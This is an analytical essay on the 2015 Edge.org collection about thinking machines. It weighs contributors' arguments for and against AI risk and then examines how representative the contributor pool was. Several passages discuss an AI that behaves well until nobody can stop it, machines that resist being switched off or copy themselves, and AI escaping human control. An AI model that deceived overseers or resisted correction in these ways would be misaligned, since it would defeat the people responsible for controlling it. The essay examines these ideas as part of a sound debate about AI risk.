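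Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion—And How to Prevent One*, made fun of the idea that AI researchers work with a substance called "Smartonium", which might explode if they put too much of it in one place. He argued that an intelligence explosion could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to build a very particular kind of system. It would need to experiment on the world, since reasoning alone rarely produces new scientific knowledge. From these experiments it would have to keep discovering shortcuts for problems that require computation which, as computer scientists then understood it, grows exponentially with the problems' size. It would then have to design new machines that used the shortcuts, and give those machines the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

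Dietterich thought that everything was safe, and potentially of great benefit, except a system giving autonomy and resources to its offspring. He knew of no system that had done this, but he thought an intelligence explosion might follow after enough attempts, so he wanted people to limit what such a system could give. Some people had objected that a devious machine could persuade its operators to give it more. Dietterich replied that this made for great science fiction, but that engineers limit the resources of new systems every day when they test them.

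Dietterich and Bostrom disagreed on this point. Engineers can easily limit a program that is not trying to get around them, but Bostrom was worried about one that is, and Dietterich's everyday experience does not settle that case. Both had signed the letter, which did not require them to agree on that question.

The lack of a signature also does not show that someone was unconcerned. Gates is not on the list of prominent signatories, but his remarks on Reddit were much closer to Hawking's than anything in the letter Norvig signed.

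## How the contributors responded to the warnings

At least one contributor read Brockman's preface before answering. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that people bring up science-fiction novels and films whenever they discuss the future of machine intelligence, and hoped that "John Brockman's admonition" would discourage them this time. The admonition comes near the end of the preface, so Bostrom had presumably also seen Hawking's sentence near the beginning. Few of the other contributors seem to have mentioned Hawking, although they would also have received his warning if Brockman sent everybody the same text.

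### Who named Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

MIRI picked the passages in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, looking for discussion of what AIs might want and what might happen as a result. The table shows how many of these excerpts, and how many of sixteen complete essays, contain each name or term. Five essays are in both groups.

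| Name or term | 32 excerpts | 16 complete essays |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | 0 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | 0 | 1 |
| The open letter | 0 | 1 |
| Nick Bostrom, in someone else's essay | 2 | 1 |
| "Superintelligence" or "superintelligent" | 1 | 4 |
| Hollywood | 2 | 1 |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote the only essay here that names Hawking or Musk. *The Singularity* (Dennett, 2015) lists both, along with the philosopher David Chalmers, as "illustrious converts" to something like an urban legend. Only Tegmark, whose institute released the open letter, mentions it in his essay. Norvig (2015) names Bostrom and disagrees with him in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, while Russell cites him in agreement.

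These figures cover 43 of the 187 entries, and neither group is a random sample. MIRI left out the psychologists, philosophers and physicists. It also excerpted only part of each essay, so the figures in the first column are minimums. For example, *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky 2015) uses the word "superintelligence" in its first paragraph, but MIRI's excerpt comes from further down.

Counting names is also a poor way to measure how many contributors were responding to the warnings, because many discussed the danger without mentioning the people who had made it famous. Sheizaf Rafaeli, for instance, suspected that the arrival of thinking machines would be "less dramatic or traumatic than feared by some", but didn't name anyone who feared it. In 21 of the 32 excerpts, on a fairly generous reading, the writer takes a view on whether machines could harm people, displace them or escape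 their control. MIRI was looking for passages on this subject, so the proportion in the whole collection is probably lower.

### Arguments against the danger

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, wrote that fears of runaway AI "are not even remotely well grounded". He thinks that when people see a machine perform a task well, they assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. A chess program can beat any human, but it can't teach chess except as a sparring partner, and it doesn't know it is playing a game.

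Brooks's other example is a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. In 2014 the program could not tell exactly where the baby was, so it could not help a robot that had to hold the baby's bottle. It might also have labeled a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby". He compares people who expect such programs to lead to an AI takeover with people who see a more efficient car engine and expect warp drives.

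Image programs have since learned to do several of the things on Brooks's list, but his explanation of why people overestimate machines is still a good one. It is less effective against Bostrom, whose argument is about performance. A chess program can win without knowing what chess is. Brooks could reply that taking control of the world requires competence at many things, and that the programs he describes are useless outside a single task. That is true, but it shows only that the programs of 2014 were harmless. He also wrote that nobody could tell how difficult the next steps in machine learning would be or how long they would take. If so, it is hard to see how he could be confident that the danger was far away. Bostrom also thought there was little information about timing, and concluded that people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates. Yudkowsky stressed that being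 concerned about superintelligence did not mean expecting it soon.

Roger Schank was even more dismissive, writing that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of". He thought a machine that could walk, talk and chew gum would first be used as a household robot. He wrote that human servants are annoying because they have human needs, but that a robot would have none, and nobody would have any reason to give it the ability to form a union.

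Russell also wrote about household robots, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought they would have to share much of the human value system. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to know that it may throw away yesterday's newspaper but not a child's drawing. It could make this mistake because it has no human needs and doesn't understand the needs of people. Russell was worried about mistakes like this rather than rebellion, and Schank is probably right that such a robot wouldn't rebel.

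Several psychologists argued that machines lack the motives that evolution gave to living things. In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, Baumeister (2015) wrote that a computer is a tool that people designed and that it doesn't care whether it survives. Tegmark's answer to this kind of argument is that many AI systems have goals because programmers gave them some. He added that the goals need not be malevolent to cause harm, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam will flood an anthill that is in the way even though they don't hate ants.

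Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, considered a machine that harms people by pursuing its programmed goal too well, such as one so good at commandeering energy that it ignored human safety. He thought this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. In his view, progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time to learn from each new version, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Engineers would need the same common sense that had gone into food processors and table saws, not a new moral philosophy.

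This is a better argument than the one about alpha males because it explains why a badly chosen goal might not matter. It works as long as each version's faults show up while people can still fix them. A table saw cannot learn to get around its guard, but if a machine could work out that it was better to behave well until nobody could stop it, as Bostrom feared, engineers would wrongly conclude from the early versions that the design was safe. Pinker and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about whether dangerous faults would show up early, and neither could settle that with evidence from the machines of 2015.

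Pinker also doubted that anyone would build a human-like mind, because he thought there would never be enough money in it. He argued that a program that predicts epidemics doesn't need to know how to attract a mate, just as a car doesn't need to copy a horse.

### Norvig on the limits of intelligence

Norvig accepted more of the worriers' case than most of the other critics did. He agreed that nobody knew how to build large AI systems safely, but pointed out that the same was true of other large systems. His example was the internal combustion engine, which had served people well in many ways but was also causing a million deaths a year.

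He knew Russell's argument about machines that maximise a badly chosen utility function, and agreed that "if we describe the wrong desires" we get the wrong results. His example was the American Constitution. The framers made an error about slavery, and more than 600,000 people died in the course of correcting it with the Thirteenth Amendment. This is an odd example to reassure people with. The country survived because enough people could see the error and had the power to correct it, but Russell and Bostrom were worried about a machine that might resist correction.

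Norvig's more original argument was that people overrate intelligence. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without coming up with a solution. He doubted that Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", a mind like a human one but a thousand times faster, would have done any better. At that speed, an hour equals about six weeks of uninterrupted thought, and Norvig is surely right that six weeks wouldn't be enough. He also mentioned problems that no amount of cleverness can solve because they need too much computation.

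But a machine doesn't have to solve every problem in order to be dangerous. It only has to be better than people at the ones that matter in a conflict with them, and people can't solve the impossible ones either. Making peace is also an unusually hard test, since it requires the agreement of people who hate each other. A machine trying to obtain money or computers would not need that. (Bostrom's book also discusses minds that think better than ours, not just faster.)

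Norvig worried most about unemployment. In earlier industrial revolutions, work had changed over generations, but he thought that this time it might change within years.

### Whether the warnings were a distraction

Dennett objected that the warnings drew attention away from a more urgent danger. He thought people were about to hand control of civilisation to machines that could not think, through a series of sensible steps. People already used calculators for their speed and satellite navigation because it kept track of their location better than they could. If a program became better than any doctor at diagnosis, a doctor who overruled it would risk a lawsuit. Eventually, people might lose their own skills and trust the machines with decisions they did not understand. He thought an internet crash could already cause enough panic to destroy society in a few days.

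The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan had a similar concern. Programmers can understand each step their program takes, but it takes billions of them, and the resulting behaviour can be a mystery even to the programmers. This makes it hard to tell when a machine has reached a part of the problem that it isn't good at. They thought people might eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but should first worry about machines making decisions they weren't intelligent enough to make.

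These are good reasons to worry about ordinary software, but a weak argument against worrying about superintelligence. Dennett said that Hawking's scenario resembled an urban legend because it combined some scientific plausibility with a delicious shudder, but he did not show that it was impossible. His own scenario would make Hawking's worse, since people who had given up their skills and handed control to machines would find it harder to take control back. The two concerns compete for attention and money, but research into what a program is doing would help with both.

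Dylan Evans, who ran a company called Projection Point, was much ruder in *The Great AI Swindle* (Evans, 2015). He thought that worrying about superintelligence was a kind of foolishness found only in very clever people, and he compared the argument for it to the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If the wallet holds *w* and the mugger pays back *R* with probability *p*, Pascal's expected gain is *pR* − *w*, which is positive whenever *R* is greater than *w*/*p*. If the wallet holds $100 and there is one chance in a billion that the mugger will pay, any promise of more than $100 billion is enough. The mugger can promise any amount, so Pascal will always hand over his wallet if he follows the formula.

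Evans thought that advocates of AI safety did the same thing by imagining billions of future people who live for billions of years. With so much at stake, even a tiny chance of preventing a disaster seems to justify spending millions of dollars. This objection is serious for any case that depends on a tiny probability, and Russell had invited it in November by asking for only "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". But the comparison fails if the probability is substantial. Bostrom wrote in his essay that superintelligence will probably arrive one day and could well be the best or the worst thing in human history. Evans needed to show that this was wrong, but he didn't try, and he even allowed that superintelligent machines might pose some danger.

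Evans also accused the worriers of narcissism and of making a good living from rich donors. As evidence, he noted that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, refused to endorse any of their organisations. But the grant-making group that grew out of GiveWell, now Coefficient Giving, soon recommended Bostrom's book as the most detailed argument for one such risk, though it did not endorse everything in the book. The group also helped pay for the research grants that followed the open letter. Evans's question about who benefits would apply equally to people who earn their living from AI and say it is safe.

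### Arguments for taking the danger seriously

In his essay on responsibility, Russell wrote that when an AI system makes excellent decisions in pursuit of a bad goal, its designers say the goal was wrong but the system isn't at fault, an excuse nobody would accept from a person. He therefore wanted machines to learn what people value as well as how the world works. He thought powerful machines with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems", but that research on teaching them human values was also worth doing for the sake of self-driving cars.

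People disagree about values, which is an obvious difficulty for Russell's programme. In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Russell's views, a commenter objected that no machine could be aligned with two people who wanted different things. This may make a perfect solution impossible. However, almost everyone would agree that the machine shouldn't exterminate them, so a partial solution may still be possible.

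In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) repeated his argument about self-preservation and resources, and wrote that most systems would also achieve their goals better by copying themselves. This conflicts with the answer from Joshua Bongard, a Vermont roboticist, who thought the danger would depend on how much leeway people gave a machine. He thought a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt "the best way possible" would be useful and dull, while one told to survive, reproduce and improve would leave humans very little time. If Omohundro was right, the first machine might adopt the second machine's aims, because it can't remove widgets if somebody has switched it off. But to do so it would have to be much cleverer than widget sorting requires, which supports Bongard's view.

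Omohundro rejected the idea that nobody could control a very powerful machine, since it would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. His example was a 500-bit cryptographic key, which has about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> possible values. He wrote that even a quantum computer the size of the universe could not have found such a key since the big bang. But an intruder doesn't have to guess the key if there is a bug in the software or a weakness in the mathematics. Omohundro acknowledged that existing computer systems were "woefully inadequate" and wanted to replace them with software that mathematicians could prove secure.

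Yudkowsky addressed the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to be good. He began with the philosopher David Hume's 1739 observation that writers tend to slip from what is the case to what ought to be. He then imagined one future in which a great variety of mostly happy minds live across many galaxies, and another in which something has turned most of the available matter into paperclips. Two minds could agree on every fact about both futures and still rank them in opposite orders because they had different goals. Teaching more facts to the one that preferred paperclips would therefore not necessarily change its mind.

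Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist, expected machines to become moral. He thought they would probably learn that cooperation is beneficial and that diversity helps a society survive. He also thought people should let them develop an ethics superior to our own. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out, because cooperation might be useful to a machine with almost any goal. But it would be useful only while the machine needed its partners or they could harm it. If the machine became strong enough to manage without people, Helbing would need another reason to expect it to treat them well.

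Jaan Tallinn compared AI with genetic engineering and synthetic viruses, where careful analysis had usually led to treaties and safety rules. He thought AI needed at least as much care because it could be used to develop other technologies, perhaps without human help. The comparison slightly favours his side, since biologists already had the organisms they were regulating. Tomaso Poggio, who studies the brain and machine vision at MIT, accepted part of Tallinn's conclusion but did not share his fear. Poggio thought intelligence was a collection of solutions to separate problems, so a superhuman machine was unlikely to appear suddenly. He was excited about thinking machines but suggested that an independent international organisation might monitor the technology.

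Dietterich took a middle position. In his essay, he accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible but argues that engineers can prevent it by limiting the resources that a system gives to the machines it designs. He and Omohundro both worried about machines making copies, but Dietterich thought people could refuse them permission, while Omohundro thought most goals would give a machine a reason to make them. Dietterich took the same middle position in a 2015 statement with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which the philosopher Vincent Müller quoted in an editorial, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They placed doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than to fact, but urged their colleagues to study the risks.

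### The alarm as a media story

Some contributors were more interested in why so many people were suddenly talking about AI. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), thought that Hollywood's "very negative portrayals" of AI helped to explain the doomsday images in the media. Those portrayals do not explain why Russell was worried, and the founders did not suggest that they did. They expected slow progress, which they wrote would disappoint the optimists but give researchers time to think about safety.

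Pamela McCorduck wrote in her answer on Edge that, "contrary to the headlines", experts had already begun to deal with the problem. Her example was AI100, a study based at Stanford that Horvitz and his wife Mary had funded to run for a hundred years.

The physicist Gershenfeld (2015) argued in *Yes, But* that alarm is a normal stage in the life of a technology. At first, repeated doubling attracts little attention because the numbers are small. When they become large, people who haven't been following announce a revolution or a catastrophe. Finally, growth runs into limits, the curve flattens into an S shape, and the extreme hopes and fears disappear. Gershenfeld thought that AI was going through this process in 2015.

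The trouble is that the early part of an S-shaped curve contains very little information about where it will flatten. Take the curve

*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2<sup>−*t*</sup>),

which begins at 1, nearly doubles with each step at first, and eventually levels off at *L*. After three steps it has reached about 7.5 if *L* is 100 and about 8.0 if *L* is 10,000. Somebody with slightly inaccurate measurements couldn't tell the two apart, although one will end up a hundred times higher than the other. AI could follow Gershenfeld's curve exactly and still level off far above human ability.

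He also pointed out that people had expected both doom and salvation from steam trains, gunpowder and nuclear power. This is a good reason to be suspicious of both predictions about AI. It is weaker evidence against extinction, because anyone alive to look back will find that humans have survived so far.

### Essays about something else

Ursula Martin, a computer scientist, wrote about saltmarshes and wondered what kind of machine could take part in the slow interaction between people, land and water over several centuries. She suggested that the whole coast might be seen as a "landscape machine". Brian Christian, who writes about computers, wrote that people apologise when they ask a stranger for directions because they are using a human being to do something a phone could do. He suspected that by the next century it might also be rude to ask someone whether a necklace would suit a particular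 person, since any mind could answer.

Others answered only the question about thinking. In *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, the psychologist Trehub (2015) argued in three sentences that a machine has no point of view, so people have to supply the meaning of whatever it produces. The linguist Enfield (2015), in *They Don't Think Socially*, observed that a computer calculating someone's tax bill does not consider how it should tell the person the result. Samuel Arbesman suggested that people might take pride in their machines' achievements as parents do in their children, a feeling known in Yiddish as *naches*.

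These people may still have been worried. Christian could have been terrified of superintelligence and still have preferred to write about directions. Eleven of MIRI's 32 excerpts contain no view on whether machines might harm people or escape their control, even though MIRI was looking for discussion of what AIs might want and do. Those contributors could answer the Edge question without discussing the warnings.

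### What contributors had thought before

Omohundro's essay opens with the events of 2014, including new autonomous weapons, billions of dollars in investment and "an increase in public concern". Its argument that machines would resist being switched off comes from his 2008 work. The news gave him an occasion to repeat the argument and some fresh examples, but his belief in it did not depend on warnings such as Hawking's.

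Russell had also known the argument for years. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that his 2009 textbook mentions Omohundro and Yudkowsky. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes his Edge essay alongside another text in which he predicted that control and safety would become central to AI as the field matured. One passage in his January essay is probably a reaction, though not to the headlines. He mentions people who had said that there was no conceivable risk "for centuries to come", which is close to what Brooks had written on Edge in November.

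Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn and Yudkowsky argue more directly for work on AI safety than the other writers in MIRI's list. By the time MIRI published its excerpts, the first three were advisers to the institute and Yudkowsky worked there. There is no sign that the 2014 warnings persuaded them of the need for this work, though the warnings may have brought them a larger audience.

The evidence about Brooks doesn't go back as far. His November comment shows that he dismissed the danger before Hawking spoke to the BBC, but by then Musk had been talking about it for months. His example of the baby photograph drew on very recent research, so he had at least updated the argument. He has also distinguished performance from competence when the subject was not an AI takeover. In a Scientific American interview about humanoid robots, summarised by MIT News, he said that seeing a robot do one thing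 well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". He seems to have applied a general view about robots to the warnings, although the interview doesn't show when he first held it.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2015) compared Brockman's books to poetry collections because, when reading both, he tends to rush on to the next piece before he has digested the last. By December he had read only a minority of the essays, mostly by people whose positions he already knew. He thought many of these essays did an excellent job in very little space, and singled out Yudkowsky's.

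This test works best for people who had long written about AI, and most of the contributors had not. Mario Livio was one of the few outsiders who described what had been on their minds when the question arrived. In *Intelligent Machines* (2015), he connected Hawking's warning about AI with an earlier one, from 2010, that an advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us. He wrote that together the two warnings could imply that people should neither look for intelligent aliens nor try to build superior machines.

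## Who was asked, and whether they represented elite opinion

Livio, an astrophysicist, was a more typical contributor than Russell or Omohundro, because only about a tenth of the 192 contributors were AI researchers. How much this matters depends on the meaning of "elite", which can cover people famous for their ideas, people who build AI and people who run the companies that sell it.

### Public intellectuals, AI researchers and industry leaders

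The easiest way to find the AI researchers is to start with the 32 essays that MIRI attributed to computer scientists and software engineers. These make up 17% of the collection and have 35 authors, but not all of them work on AI. They include the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Ross Anderson, the publisher Tim O'Reilly, the quantum physicist Seth Lloyd and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan.

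Sixteen of the 35 had made their careers mainly outside AI, machine learning and robotics. The other nineteen were Joscha Bach, Bongard, Brooks, Dietterich, Hassabis, Marti Hearst, Daniel Hillis, Bart Kosko, Legg, Norvig, Omohundro, Alex Pentland, Poggio, Russell, Schank, Terrence Sejnowski, Shanahan, Suleyman and Yudkowsky. One could exclude Pentland, who mostly uses data to study how people behave, or include Tom Griffiths, a psychologist who builds computer models of human thought, but the total would still be close to twenty.

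The best evidence on industry leaders is the job titles Edge prints beside the names. Seven of the nineteen AI researchers had also founded a company or held a senior post at one: DeepMind's three founders, Brooks, Hillis, Norvig and Schank. Another nine people had founded, run or invested in a technology company, or worked at a large one: Chris DiBona, Esther Dyson, Juan Enriquez, Dylan Evans, Timo Hannay, O'Reilly, Tallinn, Michael Vassar and Alexander Wissner-Gross. This count is generous, because some of the companies were tiny.

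| Group | Contributors, out of 192 |
|---|---|
| AI researchers who were not industry leaders | 12 |
| Industry leaders who were not AI researchers | 9 |
| Both | 7 |
| Neither | 164 |

Edge has updated some of the titles since 2015, and borderline cases could change any of these figures by a few people, but not enough to alter the overall pattern. The 164 were public intellectuals, meaning they were known for explaining ideas to a general audience, and so were most of the other 28. Edge chose people for this, so the collection can reasonably represent public intellectuals who write about science.

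It is a poor guide to industry leaders. None of the sixteen ran a large technology company. The five who worked at one all worked for Google, which had bought DeepMind a year earlier. Edge lists nobody at Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. (It does list the novelist Douglas Coupland as artist in residence at Google, and the musician D. A. Wallach as artist in residence at Spotify.)

The nineteen AI researchers were too few to give a precise idea of what their field thought. Even if Brockman had drawn them at random and they had split evenly on some question, the margin of error would have been about 22 percentage points in either direction. They were also not a random sample. Eleven of them had signed the open letter or gone to the meeting in Puerto Rico, compared with nine of the other 173 contributors. The eight with no known connection to either included Brooks and Schank, two of the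 most dismissive writers in the collection, and Kosko, who pointed out that learning algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications and so are unlikely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world". There was less reason to invite an AI researcher who was working on, say, speech recognition and had no strong opinion about the danger.

Newspapers and universities mostly described the contributors as eminent. The University of Vermont called them "luminaries and Nobel Prize winners", which was accurate, though only two of the 192, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, had won a Nobel Prize by January 2015. The economist Richard Thaler and DeepMind's Hassabis won theirs later.

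### Fields, countries and the share of women

The largest group was made up of about 38 psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, who outnumbered the AI researchers two to one. There were also 23 physicists and astronomers, not counting Lloyd and Gershenfeld, whom MIRI had grouped with the computer professionals. Between 25 and 30 were writers, journalists and editors. There were fewer than ten philosophers and fewer than ten scholars of literature or history.

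This mix probably explains some of what the essays were about. A psychologist is likely to compare thinking machines with people, and several concluded that machines lack the motives that evolution gave us. But a wide range of fields is not a fault in itself. MIRI warned readers not to assume that computer scientists were uniquely qualified to make predictions about AI. It called psychology and neuroscience highly relevant, and said that mathematics and physics could help explain the limits of thought, and economics and sociology how people develop and use technology. A neuroscientist may well know more than a programmer about whether thinking requires a body, but neither has special knowledge of whether people could switch off a machine much cleverer than themselves.

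Four of the journalists worked for The New York Times or its magazine: John Markoff, Barbara Strauch, Quentin Hardy and Virginia Heffernan. Two more were editors: Andrian Kreye at the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Luca De Biase at Nova 24, the technology supplement of an Italian business newspaper. Both publications printed selections of the answers. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo wrote about the collection on 13.7, a science blog she wrote with two other contributors, Marcelo Gleiser and Stuart Kauffman. Some of the press coverage on Edge's page therefore came from people or newspapers involved in the project, which makes it weaker evidence of how outsiders saw the contributors.

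Thirty-two of the 192 contributors, or one in six, were women. Eleven of the 32 studied the mind or behaviour. Only two, Hearst and Ursula Martin, were among the 35 contributors MIRI classed as computer professionals, and only Hearst was among the nineteen AI researchers.

Judging by where they worked, roughly seven in ten contributors were in the United States and about one in seven in Britain. Most of the rest were in continental Europe, with a few in Canada, Australia, Israel and Latin America. Nobody's main job was in Africa, China, India or Japan. The group was less international than El Mundo's phrase "some of the brightest minds on the planet" implied. The absence of China and Japan matters most for a question about thinking machines, since Japan's Fifth Generation project had helped get Brockman's own circle talking about AI in the 1980s.

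People worried about existential risk were well represented by comparison. Three of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn, wrote answers, as did at least five of its scientific advisers, Bostrom, Church, Rees, Russell and Wilczek. A proportional sample of opinion about AI would be unlikely to include eight people from one small organisation. But Brockman was looking for interesting essays, and in December 2014 these were obvious people to ask.

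### Who was missing

The collection has no essay by Hawking, Musk or Gates, the three most famous people to express concern about AI that winter, or by Lanier, whose criticism of such concern Edge had published in November. The absence of the famous three hurt the worried side less than their fame suggests, because Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky explained the danger much better than Hawking or Musk had. But nobody else in the collection made Lanier's argument about unpaid translators quite as he had.

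The gaps among AI researchers are more serious. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had led the revival of neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, did not contribute. Nor did Andrew Ng, who had helped bring the technique into industry. The collection did include some experts, since DeepMind's founders used neural networks and Sejnowski had worked on them since the 1980s. But several of the people who wrote about the technique at any length were outsiders, and they disagreed about what had driven its progress. Kosko credited faster computers and not any fundamentally new algorithms, and Hearst wrote much the same about speech recognition. Brooks agreed that computing power and data were necessary, but said that the new systems also relied on scientific innovations. Their disagreement affects whether progress would continue as long as computers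 kept getting faster or would also depend on discoveries that nobody could schedule. Hinton, LeCun or Bengio could have told readers which innovations Brooks had in mind and how much they mattered.

It is unclear whether any of these people received an invitation. Three years earlier, Brockman had sent his annual question to Musk, Gates, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the two founders of Google, among others, according to Byline Times' *How Epstein Infiltrated the Silicon Valley Network Behind Trump’s New Tech Order*. None of the five is in the 2015 collection. Industry leaders are scarce there either because they did not answer or because Brockman did not ask them, depending on whether he used a similar mailing list in 2014. In the 2011 email, he hoped for early answers from only about a third of the recipients, which suggests that he was used to such people ignoring him.

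### How people got into the pool

Edge had no application form or elections for contributors, but one way in was through Brockman's literary agency. Gopnik disclosed that he represented her. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov, also a client, wrote in The New Republic in 2019 that Pinker, Dennett and Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab were clients too. They and Gopnik all answered the 2015 question. Brockman also represented Heffernan for her writing about technology. In *The billionaires' eugenics project*, a 2026 article for the British website The Nerve, she recalled that he had described Edge to her as an intellectual salon and communicated with its members by mass email.

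There is no public figure for how many of the 192 were clients. Whatever the number, an agent's contacts will differ from a list of experts. To sell books, agents look for people who have a striking idea and can explain it to strangers. A book by a researcher who thought it was too early to say whether AI might be dangerous would be harder to sell.

Morozov wrote that the agency did not pressure its authors to get involved with Edge. He answered the question every year from 2010 to 2013, then stopped because Brockman insisted that contributors keep away from politics. This is one case of someone leaving the pool for a reason connected with his opinions. Morozov writes about the political effects of technology, and in 2015 he would probably have commented on who owned the thinking machines.

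Some contributors wrote about politics despite Brockman's dislike of the subject. Anderson wrote about surveillance, and reported that an AI system needs only four Facebook "likes" on average to tell whether somebody is straight or gay. Kai Krause, a software designer, laughed at the idea of one large machine taking over, but he feared what insurers, drug companies and the military would do with the AI systems they were already licensing. Pentland wanted a global system to gather reliable data and distribute resources, perhaps in place of much of the existing bureaucracy. He thought its main danger would be the concentration of power. Bach expected intelligent machines to have, at first, the motives of the corporations and governments that used them.

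The typical contributor must have answered several times. BuzzFeed News counted a little over 900 people on Edge's list of contributors in 2019. About 160 people received the 2010 question, and 192 answered in 2015. If the collections in between were of similar size and nobody had ever written twice, the six questions from 2010 to 2015 would have accounted for all 900 people, leaving none for the other fifteen questions. Edge also invited newcomers. Rafaeli wrote that he was delighted to receive an invitation "this year", and observed that many of the others were close friends of Brockman's.

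### How selection could change the share of sceptics

Even if two-thirds of the writers who discuss the danger are sceptical of it, most of the elite might not have been sceptics. The following invented example shows how this could happen even when every essay is sincere and the essays are counted correctly.

In a hypothetical elite of 1,000 people, 400 are sceptics and 600 are worried. An editor knows more of the sceptics, so he invites 150 of them and only 100 of the worried. Some decline because they are too busy or don't like the question, and 120 sceptics and 60 worried people send him an essay. Sceptics therefore write 67% of the essays, although they are only 40% of the elite.

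The two distortions multiply. At the start there are 400/600, or 2/3, sceptics for each worried person. The editor invites 37.5% of the sceptics and 16.7% of the worried, so a sceptic is 2.25 times as likely to get an invitation. Of those invited, 80% of the sceptics and 60% of the worried reply, which favours the sceptics by another 4/3. The published ratio is therefore

2/3 × 2.25 × 4/3 = 2,

or two sceptics for each worried person. Inviting twice as many people in the same proportions would give the editor a thicker book with exactly the same bias. If the reply rates were the other way round, so that 60% of the sceptics and 80% of the worried wrote something, the share of sceptics would be 53%. To work backwards from the essays to the elite, a reader would need to know both ratios, and for the 2015 question nobody outside Edge knows either.

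If Livio's figure of about 200 invitations is right, refusals can't have made much difference overall, and the bias would have come mainly from who was invited. Judging by the 2011 email, refusals could still have mattered among entrepreneurs. The large number of psychologists may have added sceptics, while the connections between Brockman's circle and the Future of Life Institute certainly added people who were worried about AI. These effects are opposed, but there is no reason to think they cancelled out.

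### Criticism of Edge as a club

People were criticizing Edge's choice of contributors years before the AI question. In a 2010 blog post, *The Edge World Question*, the technology critic Tom Slee asked how many of the 160 or so people invited that year were women. He posted his count as an image and called Edge the new boys' club, the "same as the old boys' club". A commenter wanted a second count, of Western and non-Western contributors, and accused Edge of confusing culture with Western culture.

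Slee objected partly to Edge's opinion of itself. He quoted its claim that throughout history "only a small number of people have done the serious thinking for everybody else", and that the third culture was now taking over this job. An editor can publish essays by his friends without owing anybody an explanation for whom he left out, but the omissions are harder to excuse if he says those friends are doing the thinking for everyone.

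Nearly a decade later, BuzzFeed News found that 80% of Edge's listed contributors were male. The share in the 2015 collection was slightly higher, at 83%. This suggests that Brockman was choosing from a narrower group than "the world's finest minds". It doesn't show that women would have given different answers about AI, and no one has compared the men's and women's essays.

Heffernan went much further in her February 2026 attack, writing that Edge kept its few women away from the conferences and dinners where its male members met billionaires, that it encouraged contempt for the humanities, and that its circle had converged over the decades on a philosophy in which the powerful deserved their power. She had belonged to the circle and wrote that she might have hesitated to join if she had read the list of members more closely.

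The 2015 collection supports part of this, since it included few women and few humanities scholars. The claim about the dinners seems too strong, because guest lists that Byline Times reproduced include a few women from technology companies, though such a small number is consistent with Heffernan's main point. The claim about a shared philosophy doesn't fit the AI essays well. Kate Jeffery worried that machines would learn racism and sexism, and Pentland insisted on equal control of AI and equal access to it. Hillis compared thinking machines to corporations and governments, which people had designed to serve the common good but which then "developed goals of their own". Heffernan was writing about Edge's whole history, particularly its interest in genetics and evolutionary psychology, so its AI question may not be the best place to look for what she described.

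### The case for the pool

The best defence is that Brockman never said he was taking a sample. His model was Byars's plan to put a hundred brilliant people in a room. According to Nieman Reports, Byars thought it would be folly to seek the sum of human knowledge by reading the six million volumes in a Harvard library, and expected the conversation in the room to produce a synthesis of all thought. The plan was absurdly ambitious, but choosing the hundred people at random would not have improved it, because it was not an opinion poll.

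Brockman did well at including the best arguments on each side, as a collection like this should. Bostrom, Russell, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had done as much as anyone to develop the case for concern, and Pinker, Brooks and Norvig were among its most capable critics. Many contributions fell in between. Wissner-Gross, who had signed the open letter, expected intelligent machines to treat people well out of self-interest. He thought they would try to keep as many future options open as possible, and so would avoid destroying things, which is hard to undo. In case he was wrong, he suggested designing them to maximise humanity's freedom of action rather than their own. Sejnowski predicted that AI would make people smarter, and noted that human chess players had improved by practising with programs after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

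A German notice of the translated book, which Edge reprinted in 2018, described the essays as "equally pessimistic and optimistic" but gave no count. Even an exactly equal split could have come from Brockman's taste as an editor rather than from elite opinion, since an editor who wants a lively book will look for people who disagree.

The collection is therefore good evidence that an argument was circulating among well-known people in January 2015, but not of how many of them believed it. Edge did not make this distinction clear. Its page surrounded the answers with newspaper quotations about "the brightest minds in the known universe", which would lead most readers to assume that any agreement among the contributors deserved some weight.

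### Who paid for Edge

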